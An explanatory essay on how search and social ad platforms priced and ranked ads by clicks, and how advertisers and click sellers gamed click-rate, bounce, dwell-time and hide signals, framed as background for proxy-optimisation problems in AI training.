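# How advertising platforms fought gaming of click-based objectives, and what carries over to training AI

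## How click auctions work and who gains from gaming them

Search engines and social networks are free to use because advertisers pay for them. A search ad is a short text with a link, placed beside or above the ordinary results; a feed ad is a paid post among the unpaid ones. In 2021 advertisers spent more than $150 billion to reach people using general search engines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the government's antitrust case against Google. Search platforms chose early on to sell clicks, and later used clicks to decide which ads got the best places. Some advertisers, website owners and professional click sellers then learned to produce clicks that reflected no real interest. The platforms have spent more than two decades on countermeasures, and the results are relevant to a newer problem, because AI developers also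 train their models to raise a score that only approximates what the developers want.

### How a platform sells a click

From 1994, websites sold advertising much as magazines did. An advertiser negotiated a flat fee for a thousand showings, usually with a minimum of a few thousand dollars a month (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*). In 1997 GoTo.com, a start-up that later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, began to auction individual search terms instead. A travel agent could bid a price per click for the word "Hawaii" and pay only when somebody clicked the link. Charging per click was a compromise between advertisers, who would rather pay per sale, and platforms, which would rather charge per showing.

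A new auction runs for every search while the page loads. Google's *The ad auction* uses a search for "pizza delivery" as its example. Google's software finds the ads whose keywords (the search terms an advertiser has chosen) match the query, removes those that target another country, have been disapproved, or fall below a minimum standard of quality, and ranks the rest. The next person to search for the same words may see a different order because the context differs and advertisers can change their bids at any time.

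Order matters because attention falls off quickly down the page. Feng, Bhargava and Pennock (2007), in *Implementing Sponsored Search in Web Search Engines*, fitted a curve to Overture's click data from 2003 and found that an ad's clicks fell by a factor of about 1.43 with each position down the page. An ad in fifth place would therefore get roughly a quarter of the clicks it would get in first.

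Platforms took some time to find a good rule for what the winner pays. GoTo charged each advertiser its own bid. Edelman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two ad places, the upper drawing 200 clicks an hour and the lower 100, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to stay ahead of the $2 one, the $10 advertiser bids $2.02, the $4 advertiser raises its bid to $2.03, and so on. In a similar example in *Sponsored search*, Jansen and Mullen (2008) show that the weaker bidder eventually gives up and drops back to the minimum, the stronger one lowers its bid too, and the bids start rising again. Advertisers bought software robots to do the bidding. If only the $10 advertiser has a fast robot, the platform collects at most $2.02 a click, however much the top two advertisers value their traffic.

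Google's AdWords Select, which opened in February 2002, charged each advertiser just enough to beat the competitor one place below. If the three advertisers bid what a click is worth to them, the first pays about $4 for each of 200 clicks and the second about $2 for each of 100, and neither gains by changing its bid. But bidding a click's full value is not always the best policy under this rule. If the second place drew 199 clicks an hour instead of 100, the advertiser that values a click at $10 could bid $3, take second place at $2 a click, and make a profit of $1,592 an hour, compared with $1,200 in first place. Still, the rule removed most of the reason for the penny-by-penny bidding wars, and Overture soon copied it.

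Facebook prices its ads differently, using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which an advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others (Varian and Harris, 2014, *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*). In the example, the $10 advertiser takes 100 clicks from the $4 advertiser (worth $400) and pushes the $2 advertiser off the page (another $200), so it owes $600 an hour, or $3 a click. The price still depends on the competition, and a low bidder can still set what a high bidder pays.

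### Ranking by bid alone, and the 0.5% rule

GoTo ranked ads by bid alone, regardless of whether users wanted them. Because advertisers paid only when somebody clicked, they could bid high on a popular but barely related term, take the top position, and pay only for the occasional stray visitor. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.00 per click and gets 5 clicks in a thousand showings, while another bids $0.50 and gets 50. Even if both pay their full bids, the platform earns $5 from the first ad and $25 from the second, yet ranking by bid puts the first ad on top.

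How often this happened depended on who was bidding. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that ranking by bid alone did nearly as well as ranking that also counted clicks when the advertisers willing to pay most were also the most relevant, which they expected to be the normal case. Overture still screened listings with software and human editors, and could shut down those that drew too few clicks.

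Google (2002) announced that an ad's place would depend on both the bid and the click-through rate (CTR), the share of an ad's showings that end in a click. Google also set a minimum CTR for each keyword. If a keyword stayed below 0.5%, or one click in 200 showings, Google first slowed and eventually disabled it, so the ad no longer appeared for that search term. The details survive mainly on WebmasterWorld, a forum for people who run websites, where a Google representative answered questions under the name AdWordsAdvisor. In July 2005 the representative quoted the 0.5% minimum from Google's help pages in reply to Tiber (2005), a new advertiser who had asked in *Slowing Ad Delivery threshold* exactly when a low CTR became a problem. If the complaint by Dooglebug (2002) in *Minimum CTR now 1%* is accurate, Google had changed the minimum at least once.

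A single cutoff brought several problems, and advertisers met all of them.

Noise was one problem with the click-rate cutoff. *Why is my keyword disabled?* (Jon12345, 2005) quotes Google's help text, which said that borderline keywords got a thousand showings or more and clear failures were cut off sooner. At the 0.5% cutoff, a thousand showings should produce five clicks. A keyword with a true rate of 0.7% would get fewer than five by chance about one time in six.

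The score was also partly hidden from advertisers. Google disabled Jon12345's keyword even though its reported CTR was 0.9%. Another forum member explained that Google judged keywords only by clicks on its own pages, while the reports advertisers saw also included partner sites such as AOL. Ads in lower positions also earn fewer clicks, however good they are. *0.5% cannot be the criteria* (bumpski, 2004) quotes a reply in which AdWordsAdvisor said that the standard was slightly lower for each lower position.

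Dooglebug raised a more fundamental objection, that a higher floor on click-through rate (CTR) would make it "harder to qualify traffic". Qualifying traffic means wording an ad so that only likely buyers click, for instance by stating the price. This spares other users a wasted visit, which the advertiser would have to pay for. But it also lowers the ad's CTR, so a floor penalizes the ad.

Advertisers got around the floor by deleting a disabled keyword and setting it up again in a new group of ads, where it started with a clean record.

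Google (2005) dropped the cutoff that July, conceding that the system felt like "keyword roulette" to advertisers. It replaced the fixed minimum bid of five cents with one that started at one cent and rose as quality fell, so a weak keyword could run if its advertiser paid more. In the thread *Google to Change Keyword Status Algo* (Tiber, 2005), AdWordsAdvisor quoted Google's product managers, who explained that the new "Quality Score" was the old predicted click-through rate (CTR) under another name. Advertisers in the thread saw a risk that somebody willing to lose money could now fill a page with ads that nobody clicked, and that users might learn to ignore the other ads. Google still sets a fixed minimum for nonprofits, which get their search advertising free and so can't be charged more for weak keywords. Its *Ad Grants Policy Compliance Guide* requires them to keep a CTR of 5% each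 month, and Google may temporarily deactivate an account that falls short two months in a row.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Google wanted ads that users found useful, partly because users who find the ads useless may leave for another search engine. It could not count usefulness, so it used clicks as a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing they actually want. Gaming is raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to track. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

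If a hotel advertises "Double rooms from $90, near the station", the ad's CTR is a fair guide to how many searchers want such a room. But when the platform gives better places to ads with a higher CTR, the hotel next door can write "You won't believe tonight's price", get twice the clicks by attracting people who are merely curious, and move above the first hotel, whose ad told users what they needed to know. This raises the measured CTR but makes the ads less useful.

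Advertisers responded to the incentive quickly, and much of what they did was harmless. MarketingExperiments' *Google Adwords Select Tested*, an early guide for advertisers, recommended putting the user's search term in the ad, because Google highlighted matching words and anything eye-catching would raise CTR. An ad that repeats the search term may well be more relevant, or may only look it, but the CTR is the same either way. The guide also noted that clicks were a proxy for advertisers too, since "Traffic is a means to an end (the sale)." A seller of hotel rooms who pays for each click loses money on people who are only curious, which puts some limit on misleading ads, but only for advertisers who need satisfied customers.

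### Who exploits a click objective

Advertisers therefore gain most from misleading ads when they profit from visits that users will regret. A site that takes card details for a worthless subscription, or that shows its visitors more ads, can make money from clicks that would lose the hotel money. A high CTR also gets its ads better positions, often at a lower price per click. These advertisers also benefit because many people do not recognize ads. In a 2005 Pew survey that Jansen and Mullen cite, 38% of searchers did not know that sponsored and ordinary results differed.

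Website owners can profit from false clicks because Google and its competitors also place ads on other people's sites and split the price of each click with the owner. An owner can therefore make money by clicking on the ads or getting someone else to. Clicks cost about 40 cents on average in 2003, according to UC Davis' *A Look Back*, so at an even split a thousand false clicks would have earned a site $200. These profits also support click sellers, who supply false clicks using hired people or automated programs and don't need to own a site or an ad.

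A rival clicks on a competitor's ad to make the competitor pay. At 40 cents a click, fifty clicks exhaust a daily budget of $20, and the ad disappears until the next day. Because the next-best bid sets the price, the rival may also pay less for its own ad. If the $4 advertiser in the earlier example runs out of money, the $10 advertiser keeps the top place and its price falls from $4 to $2. A rival can also raise a competitor's price without clicking. Jansen and Mullen describe a bidder who values a click at $0.74 but bids $0.99 against a competitor's $1.00, which raises the competitor's price from $0.75 to $1.00. If the competitor then lowers its bid, the first bidder risks winning the place at a price above what the place is worth to it.

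The platform collects its fee whether the click came from a buyer, a person with no interest in buying, or a bot, until an advertiser complains or leaves. Feng and colleagues treat this as a conflict between present and future income, since showing more ads brings in more money now but may drive away the users on whom all later revenue depends.

### How far to trust the evidence

Much of what is publicly known about these auctions comes from people who worked for the platforms. Pennock and Schwarz worked at Yahoo's research labs when they wrote their papers, and Varian was Google's chief economist. They had access to data that outsiders lack. But Edelman and colleagues had no data to test whether some ads benefit more than others from a particular position, and they judged the effect small because Google and Yahoo both ignored it. Company papers are also a selective record, because companies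 seldom publish filters that caught nothing or experiments that reflected badly on their ad sales. Company announcements need even more careful reading. In 2002 Google promised that its pricing "automatically ensures advertisers pay the lowest amount possible". This fairly describes next-bid pricing once the other bids are in, but it omits the minimum prices that Google itself sets. In 2024 the district court found that Google had used monopoly power to charge more for search text ads than a competitive market would allow.

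Patents often describe mechanisms in more detail than papers do. A patent is good evidence that engineers had thought of a method by a certain date, but poor evidence that the method was ever used, because a company can patent methods it never uses. It can also use methods it never patents. A company may want a patent mainly to use in legal disputes. In 2004, Google gave Yahoo 2.7 million of its own shares to settle a dispute over the technology for matching ads to searches (Yuan, Abidin and colleagues, 2012, *Internet Advertising*).

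Court findings rest on documents that a company had to hand over and on witnesses whom opposing lawyers cross-examined. The Google trial lasted nine weeks and put more than 3,500 exhibits into the record. But the court was mainly deciding whether Google's contracts for default placement on phones and browsers were lawful, and the judge headed the account of the ad auction "Also Greatly Simplified". The record was also incomplete because Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, though the court declined to impose sanctions for that.

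Leaked documents can reveal what a company knew but preferred not to publish. However, the leaker chooses which ones to release, usually to support an argument, and a proposal that management soon rejected can look like an adopted policy.

Researchers can audit a platform from outside by placing test ads, buying clicks or collecting the ads that users see. These audits don't depend on the company's goodwill, but researchers have to guess at the mechanism from its outputs, and they can guess wrong. The WebmasterWorld threads are a crude version of the same thing. One member, bumpski, found keywords disabled at a CTR of 0.6% and concluded that some unnamed partner network must have set an unattainable standard. Another member suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the clicks had come from partner sites and did not count.

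## Ranking and pricing ads by predicted clicks

After Google dropped its fixed cutoff in 2005, an ad that few people clicked could still run, but it got a worse position or its advertiser paid more. To rank ads for each search, the platform predicts the chance that the user will click each ad, called the predicted click-through rate (pCTR), and multiplies it by the advertiser's bid. It then orders the ads by the result, which is roughly what the platform could earn from showing each one if advertisers paid their full bids.

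Suppose ad A bids $2.00 a click and has a predicted click-through rate (pCTR) of 2%, while ad B bids $1.00 and has a pCTR of 5%. Each ad's score is its bid times its pCTR, so A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.05, and B takes the top place despite bidding half as much. B pays the lowest bid that would have kept it there, which is A's score divided by B's pCTR (0.04 ÷ 0.05), or $0.80 a click. Google taught the same rule, with a cent added, in a training deck that the U.S. Department of Justice published in 2023. Google's full score also subtracts an allowance for the lasting effect of poor ads on users, which this example sets to zero.

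With its present ad, A would have to bid more than $2.50 to take B's place, and would pay $2.50 a click. This removes most of the gain from bidding high on barely related search terms and gives advertisers a reason to write better ads. Google tells advertisers that a relevant ad can win a higher position at a lower price, even when competitors bid more.

### How a misleading headline wins

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013), a talk on Google's prediction system, argued that paying per click aligns the parties' interests, since the search engine earns nothing from an ad that users ignore. But suppose A keeps its product and bid and adopts a misleading headline that raises its CTR to 6%. Once the predicted CTR rises to match, A scores 0.12, takes the top place from B, and pays 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or about $0.83 a click. With an honest headline, A would have had to pay three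 times as much per click for the same place.

The prediction is correct in both cases. Six users in a hundred do click the misleading ad, so a more accurate model would only lead the platform to reward it sooner. In another internal deck, Google defined a high-quality ad as one that is relevant to the search, describes the product accurately and leads to a relevant page. A click is some evidence of relevance, but users click before they find out whether the description was accurate.

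The price rule also weakens one deterrent to clickbait, which is that advertisers pay for visitors who click only out of curiosity. Over a thousand showings, B pays $40 for 50 clicks at $0.80 each. If B doubled its CTR to 10%, its price would halve to $0.40 per click, and its 100 clicks would still cost $40. Once the platform has updated its prediction, an advertiser's bill per showing equals the score of the ad below, whatever its own CTR, so an ad that stays in the same position gets the extra clicks free.

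The calculation differs slightly for A because it can't win the place without the headline. It pays $50 per thousand showings. If the 20 people who would have clicked the honest ad are worth $2.00 each, they bring in $40, so the 40 extra visitors must be worth at least 25 cents each to cover the remaining $10. A hotel might not earn that much from people who don't want a room, but a subscription scam might.

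The platform's income gives no warning either. It collects $40 per thousand showings when B wins honestly and $50 when A wins with bait.

### Estimating the click rate

A platform estimates pCTR by training a statistical model on its own logs, which record whether each past showing of an ad led to a click. Training adjusts the weight the model gives to features such as the words of the search, the wording of the ad and the user's device, until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded clicks. According to Search Engine Land's *How AI shapes Google’s Search Ads rankings revealed in trial exhibit*, Google uses large language models to interpret the search and find relevant ads, and other models to predict clicks and sales.

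Clicks are rare, so an ad's measured click rate is noisy. Measuring a true rate of 2% to within a fifth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 showings, and many ads never get that many. The usual remedy is to adjust the estimates for ads with few showings toward an average. Lahaie and McAfee's *A Bayesian Approach to Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search* gives an ad's own record a weight of m ÷ (n + m), where m is the number of observations of the ad and n is the number of observations the average counts as. If ads on a keyword average 3% and the platform counts that average as 1,000 showings, a new ad with 12 clicks in 200 showings, a rate of 6%, gets an estimate of 3.5%.

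An ad's position also distorts its click record, because users click more on ads at the top of the page. If clicks fall off down the page as they did at Overture, an ad that gets 20 clicks per thousand showings in fourth place would get about 58 in first, which makes it a better ad than one that gets 50 in first place. A platform that ignored position would keep the weaker ad on top because of clicks it got only by being there.

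The standard correction treats CTR as the product of an ad effect and a position effect, and divides out the position effect. In 2010, Yahoo's version distinguished 60 positions in the data that Lahaie and McAfee used, because the effect of third place depends on whether two ads or none appear above the ordinary results. The product is only an approximation, since some ads may depend on the top place more than others.

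Google described a harder case in *Introduction to the Search Ads Auction*, an internal presentation from 2019 that became public in 2023. Some ads never appear in the top position, but the auction requires a prediction of how they would do there. Most ads also carry extra links or text, but the auction compares them as if they had none. Google therefore ran experiments that removed these advantages from some ads and measured the difference. It used the results to check its predictions and correct the model's training.

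A model's predictions can also be right on average but too high for the ads that win, because the ads it overrates are more likely to win than the ones it underrates. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found a related problem at Microsoft, in scores that predict whether an ad meets a written standard of relevance. The scores were off by less than two percentage points on average when the model produced them, but by about eight after a round of filtering, even though the model hadn't changed. The filters had selected ads using other information, and the ads that remained were less relevant than their scores implied.

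Microsoft's engineers refitted the scores to the ads that reached the auction and tested the change for 20 days on 5% of searches in two regions. The platform showed ads 3.1% less often in one region and 9.2% less often in the other, while CTR rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, respectively. Revenue did not change significantly. The scores in that test were not click predictions, but the same check makes sense for any probability that sets a price, because advertisers are charged the wrong amount if the probability is too high or too low.

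### Trying out new ads

A platform sees clicks only on the ads it shows. It soon finds out if it has overrated an ad, but an ad it underrates stays off the page, and the mistake can last indefinitely. The platform therefore has to explore. To learn an ad's click-through rate, it occasionally shows the ad in a better position than its score merits.

The simplest way would be to put the ads in random order on some searches. However, an advertiser's bid would then buy less. Wortman, Vorobeychik and colleagues point out in *Maintaining Equilibria During Exploration in Sponsored Search Auctions* that the platform would have to give away the clicks from those searches to keep bids where they were. They propose occasionally swapping pairs of ads and holding prices fixed in the meantime.

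In an example from Wortman and colleagues, three advertisers value a click at $10, $5 and $2 and compete for two places. Any ad would be clicked 20% of the time in first place and 10% in second. The platform can swap neighboring ads, including the one without a place, up to 40% of the time before the top advertiser would do better to lower its bid. At that rate, the top advertiser expects to make 80 cents per search either in first place, where it pays $5 a click, or in second, where it pays $2. The example leaves a good deal of room for exploration, but it assumes that click rates stay constant and that advertisers know no more about them than the platform does. Wortman and colleagues show that better-informed advertisers may have some reason to change their bids, and that the platform can reduce this incentive by exploring more slowly.

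Dishonest advertisers can exploit this leniency toward new ads. If the platform assumes that a new ad will get the average click rate of 3%, an advertiser whose ad has a long record of 1% gains by deleting it and resubmitting it as new. Google's advertisers had done much the same with disabled keywords. A platform can reduce the gain by judging a new ad partly on its advertiser's earlier ones, though this somewhat disadvantages advertisers who have honestly improved. False clicks can also corrupt the estimate, unless a filter removes them before the model trains on them.

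### Squashing

Some platforms reduce pCTR's influence on the ranking with a method called squashing. They rank ads by bid × pCTR^s, where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at s = 0 the platform ranks by bid alone, as GoTo did. Thompson and Leyton-Brown report in *Revenue Optimization in the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that Yahoo's researchers publicly confirmed using squashing.

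With s = 0.5, the score uses the square root of each pCTR. In the original example, A scores 2.00 × 0.141, or 0.283, and B scores 1.00 × 0.224, or 0.224. A now wins with its honest ad and pays 0.224 ÷ 0.141, or about $1.58 a click. If bids stay the same, the four cases compare as follows.

| A's headline | Exponent s | Winner | Price per click | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Platform's income per 1,000 showings |
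|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (2%) | 1 | B | $0.80 | 50 | $40 |
| Misleading (6%) | 1 | A | $0.83 | 60 | $50 |
| Honest (2%) | 0.5 | A | $1.58 | 20 | $32 |
| Misleading (6%) | 0.5 | A | $0.91 | 60 | $55 |

Squashing partly restores the old advantage of a high bid on an ad that few people want, which is why A wins in the third row without a misleading headline. But it also makes bait more expensive. Without squashing, extra clicks add nothing to the bill of an ad that already holds its place. With s = 0.5, a misleading headline that triples A's clicks raises A's bill from $32 to $55. An honest improvement that brought in the same number of clicks would raise the bill by the same amount, so squashing also reduces the reward for writing a good ad.

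Researchers have given two different reasons for squashing, and the first is noise. High measured click rates are more likely than low ones to be partly due to luck, so the true differences between ads are usually smaller than the measured ones. Lahaie and McAfee proved that, for a wide class of statistical models, an exponent slightly below 1 improves efficiency when the platform ranks ads by their raw click rates. An efficient ranking gives the clicks to the advertisers who value them most.

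Lahaie and McAfee estimated how far below 1 the exponent should be by fitting a model to Yahoo's logs for 200 keywords in June 2010. The best exponent averaged 0.64 for keywords with fewer than 180 clicks a month and 0.78 for keywords with more. At 0.64, an ad whose measured click rate is three times another's counts as only about twice as clickable. These exponents apply to raw click rates, but Yahoo ranked ads by a trained model's predictions, and Lahaie and McAfee warn that the right exponent for those would be different. If a model already pulls estimates based on little data toward the average, squashing its output corrects for the same noise twice.

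The second reason for squashing, and historically the earlier one, is revenue. Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed squashing in 2007, and Thompson and Leyton-Brown describe Lahaie and Pennock's simulations as evidence that it can trade efficiency for revenue. Squashing raises revenue by making the runner-up a stronger competitor. If B bids $1.50 instead of $1.00, it beats A with or without squashing, but an exponent of 0.5 raises B's price from $0.80 to about $1.26. The user sees the same ad on top, and the platform collects over 50% more.

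Squashing is a fairly blunt way to raise revenue. Thompson and Leyton-Brown studied a case where two bidders competed for one ad place and one ad was twice as likely to get a click. The best exponent, 0.19, raised expected revenue from 0.208 to 0.255, while a uniform minimum price per click raised it to 0.316. Roberts, Gunawardena and colleagues, in *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions*, suggest subtracting a minimum price from each bid before multiplying by the click rate. Like squashing, this favors high bids over high click rates, and in their simulations it gave better compromises between revenue and the interests of users and advertisers. In the original example, a minimum of $0.50 would also rank A first, at $1.75 a click.

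### Squashing in the Google trial

Google's form of squashing raises every ad's pCTR toward the highest in that auction, according to *Adventures in Pricing*, an internal Google presentation from June 2018. When the leading ad has the highest pCTR, squashing strengthens the runner-up and raises the winner's price. When the runner-up has the highest pCTR, squashing strengthens the leader instead, and the price falls. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described only the first case in its 2024 opinion, but it found that winners paid more on average.

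Jerry Dischler, a Google advertising executive, testified that the main purpose of squashing was to stop a few large advertisers from winning every auction in a category. He said that Google had doubted whether this was good for users and that smaller advertisers were finding it hard to reach the top. The court rejected this explanation. After squashing, Google showed the same ads on about 95% of queries, and 88% of its revenue came from queries where the same ads held the top places. The court also found that Google judged squashing by whether it raised revenue, not by whether smaller advertisers ranked higher. A 2017 study, code-named Kabocha, described squashing as "long term revenue positive" and estimated that about half the initial gain would last once advertisers had responded.

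The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. Google runs billions of ad auctions a day, so a change to one query in twenty could still matter a great deal to small advertisers, especially if a few large ones dominated only some categories. Google's criteria for success are more telling. A smaller advertiser can break through only if the order of the ads changes, yet in an internal document Google called squashing "desirable" when prices per click rose and "undesirable" when they did not because the ads had changed places. *Adventures in Pricing* likewise treats reranking as a source of lost clicks, and lists squashing among mechanisms "specifically designed to extract value from advertisers". In a January 2018 strategy paper, Google named squashing as one of three levers for deliberately changing prices.

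Google also planned to refine squashing through a project called Potiron, which sorted queries into about 23 million clusters. The aim was to squash harder where this would lose fewer clicks and less where it would lose more, which makes sense as a way to raise prices while losing as few clicks as possible. It doesn't resemble a correction for noise, which should be strongest where there are few clicks and weaken as they accumulate.

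A platform that squashes to correct for uncertainty should therefore write down beforehand what result would show that the correction works. It can rank some searches with squashing and some without, and add up each advertiser's bid times the clicks it received. If the correction works, the total should be higher with squashing, and the best exponent should move toward 1 for ads with longer records. If the purpose is to give smaller advertisers a chance, the platform should count how often they reach the top and check whether users are worse off when they do. Higher revenue wouldn't show that squashing achieved either purpose, because squashing can raise prices even when every ad keeps its position.

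## Adding signals from after the click

A user who clicks on "You won't believe tonight's price" finds out within seconds whether the page was worth visiting, but a click predictor estimates only whether the user will click. In *Using estimated ad qualities for ad filtering, ranking and promotion*, a Google patent filed in December 2005, Wright, Pregibon and Tang (2010) observed that users can be disappointed by ads that draw many clicks and satisfied by ads that draw few. Platforms therefore added quality signals, which are any measurements other than the bid and the click that they use to rank, price or block an ad. Most of these signals concern the landing page, the web page a user reaches by clicking the ad.

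### Bounce rate

An ad's bounce rate is the share of its clicks after which the user leaves almost immediately. *Predicting Bounce Rates in Sponsored Search Advertisements*, a 2009 Google paper by Sculley, Malkin and colleagues, counts a click as a bounce if the user leaves within a fixed time, typically between 5 and 60 seconds. An advertiser can measure this on its own server by checking whether the visitor did anything else on the site. A search engine can't track what users do on the advertiser's site, so it counts a bounce when the user returns to the search engine within the time limit.

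Both methods misclassify some visitors. If a visitor reads the phone number and calls the shop, the advertiser's server records a bounce. The search engine counts a user who closes the browser in annoyance as satisfied, because that user never returns to the results. Small samples add more error. An ad with a click-through rate (CTR) of 2% gets 20 clicks in a thousand showings, and if its true bounce rate is 30%, the rate measured on those 20 clicks could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 320 clicks, or 16,000 showings.

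To test whether bounces reflect dissatisfaction, Sculley and colleagues had expert raters grade the landing pages of 7,000 ads as excellent, good, okay or bad, without telling them the bounce rates. The average bounce rate fell with each better grade, and excellent ads had less than half the rate of bad ones. But the researchers stretched all the published rates to a scale from 0 to 1 to keep the real figures private, which makes such ratios look larger than they are.

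Across several million ads, bounce rate and CTR had a correlation of −0.85, so ads with higher CTRs usually had lower bounce rates. Sculley and colleagues take this as further support for bounce rate as a guide to satisfaction, since a measure that correlates strongly with CTR is probably a fair one. But to catch misleading ads, a platform needs a signal that can flag them even when their CTR is high. The correlation leaves about 28% of the variation in bounce rates unexplained, and that includes ads with both high CTRs and high bounce rates. The researchers also discarded the top and bottom tenth of each measure as outliers, which may have removed the most misleading ads.

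Bounce rates also differ for reasons unrelated to whether an ad is honest. Ads on searches for "games" and "chat" had much higher rates than ads on searches for "books" or the names of businesses, and rates varied widely between languages. A platform therefore has to compare an ad with others on the same keyword and in the same language, or it will penalize game sites because their visitors tend to leave quickly.

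For ads with little click history, Sculley and colleagues trained a model to predict the bounce rate from the keyword, the ad's text and the landing page. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the measured rates. That helps somewhat in choosing among thousands of new ads, but is much too weak to justify rejecting any one of them. The ad's text predicted bounces better than the landing page's text did.

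An advertiser can reduce its measured bounces without satisfying visitors. If the platform counts quick returns as bounces, the advertiser can disable the browser's back button. It can also keep many curious visitors past a five-second cutoff by promising to reveal the price after a six-second countdown.

### Dwell time and long clicks

Dwell time, the time a user spends on the landing page before leaving, preserves more information than a yes-or-no record of whether the user bounced. *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (Tolomei, Haines and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,500 ads from Yahoo's ad network, each with at least 500 clicks. It labeled an ad high quality if its average dwell time was above the median for all the ads, about 62.5 seconds. Half of all ads are always low quality by this definition, so the label can rank ads but can't show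 whether they are improving overall.

Pages left open can also distort the average. If ten people leave after 20 seconds and an eleventh puts the phone down for 15 minutes with the page open, the average is 100 seconds and the ad passes. Capping the time counted for each visit, or using the median, would prevent this. A harder problem is that the same amount of time means different things on different pages. Somebody who wants a shop's address may be satisfied in ten seconds, while somebody looking for the button that cancels a subscription may stay for five minutes.

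The music service Pandora used a simpler measure for its audio ads. Listeners can't click on a sound, so Ebrahimi, Vahabi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Audio Advertisement Quality*, looked at clicks on the banner that appears while the ad plays. Most of these clicks fell near the close button in the banner's corner, and more than 90% of the clicks in that corner led to visits of under five seconds. The researchers therefore counted only "long clicks", which led to longer visits, and divided them by the number of times the ad had played. A second version counts each user once, so that repeated clicks by one person or automated account don't inflate the result. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that the measure's validity is arguable and that it may partly reflect the banner's picture rather than the audio.

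Dividing long clicks by showings still rewards bait that holds some of its visitors past the cutoff. Suppose an honest ad gets 20 clicks per thousand showings and 18 of them are long, while a misleading ad gets 60 clicks and 30 are long. The misleading ad has a much worse bounce rate (50% of clicks against 10%) but a better long-click rate (3% of showings against 1.8%). A longer cutoff would exclude more disappointed visitors, but also more of those who found what they wanted quickly.

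Dwell time is probably the easiest of these signals to inflate. An advertiser can put the price at the bottom of a long page, spread one answer over several screens, or start a video that takes a while to reach the point. Each of these raises the score while making the page worse for the user.

### Human ratings and landing-page review

A platform can also ask people whether a page is good. Raters can notice problems that a timer can't detect, such as an offer on the page that doesn't match the ad. But they are expensive, and the 7,000 ads in Google's study were a tiny fraction of the millions on its site. Raters also don't want the product, enter their card details or see next month's bill, so they could give a good grade to a subscription scam with a tidy page. A dishonest advertiser can also use cloaking, which means showing the platform's reviewers a harmless page and real users a different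 one.

Software can review every page, though less perceptively. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, collects features such as the length of the text, the number of images and whether the page fits a phone screen. Tolomei and colleagues trained a model on 45 features, including ones like these. Given one ad with long visits and one with short visits, the model picked the ad with long visits about 93% of the time. Some of its most useful features were an ad's past dwell times and bounces, which a new ad doesn't have.

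Google added a narrower check in February 2025. Google's *search ads and the importance of landing page navigation* describes a new model that predicts whether an ad leads to an unexpected page that is hard to navigate from. For example, when a user who wants a login page lands on a promotion, the ad does less harm if the promotion has a clear link to the login page.

Tolomei and colleagues at Yahoo also showed how to fool a model that rates ad quality, although they meant to help advertisers. Their algorithm searches for the smallest change to an ad's features that switches the model's prediction from low quality to high. At its best setting, it found such a change for 77% of low-quality ads. It most often recommended lowering the ratio of text to links. The researchers interpret this as a warning against pages stuffed with links, but by their definition of the ratio, an advertiser would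 lower it by cutting text or adding links. A change that improves the model's prediction need not make the page better for visitors.

### Hides and reports

Many feeds let users hide or report an ad. The hide rate is the number of hides divided by the number of showings. Bron, Zhou and colleagues examined two weeks of hides in Yahoo's news app, covering about 40 million users and 200,000 ads, in *Uncovering Bias in Ad Feedback Data Analyses & Applications*. Hides were 84% rarer than clicks, so an ad with 20 clicks per thousand showings would typically have about three hides, which makes the hide rate a noisy estimate. Still, a hide is an explicit complaint, and it can expose an ad that gets clicks because it is provocative.

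But some people complain much more than others. Young men hid ads most often and women under 44 least often. People interested in technology or retail hid more than those interested in business. A model given only information about who the users were and how they used the app, and nothing about the ads, accounted for 79% of the variation in hides between groups. The ads may still have mattered more than this suggests, because advertisers choose their audiences and some groups may have seen worse ads. Bron and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the ads from that of the users by estimating how each feature of an ad affects hides among users of the same type, and then calculating the hide rate from the ad's features alone.

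They then replayed past auctions, multiplying each ad's usual score by its chance of not being hidden. Even with hide rates known in hindsight, the change prevented only 16.7% of hides and cost 28.8% of revenue. With predicted hide rates, it prevented about 18% of hides and cost 36% to 37% of revenue, and correcting for who complains made almost no difference. These figures may overstate the loss, because a replay can't capture what users do later if they see better ads. Bron and colleagues suggest limiting the loss in advance. For example, a platform willing to give up 5% of revenue per auction would consider only the ads whose expected revenue is within 5% of the best, and show the one users are least likely to hide.

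An advertiser can lower an ad's hide rate without changing the ad by showing it to people who seldom complain. Rivals can also organize hides or reports against a competitor's ad. Counting each account only once makes such campaigns harder, as does giving less weight to users whose earlier reports were groundless.

### Turning behavior into a ranking

Wright and colleagues combine several of these signals and use human ratings to interpret them. Raters grade a set of ads, and the search engine logs what users do around each click on those ads, including how long they stay away, which other results they open and whether they search again. A statistical model learns which patterns of behavior go with good grades. It can then use the behavior around each click on an unrated ad to estimate the probability that the ad is good.

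A companion patent by the same inventors, *Estimating ad quality from observed user behavior*, lists 45 possible signals and explains many of them. If a user quickly searches again, the ad probably didn't help. A user who returns to an ad after looking at others probably found it the most interesting. Because some people read faster than others, the model can compare a visit with the same user's average. The list also includes the price the advertiser paid, on the assumption that advertisers who pay more have better ads, but using that signal would let an advertiser raise its quality estimate by paying more.

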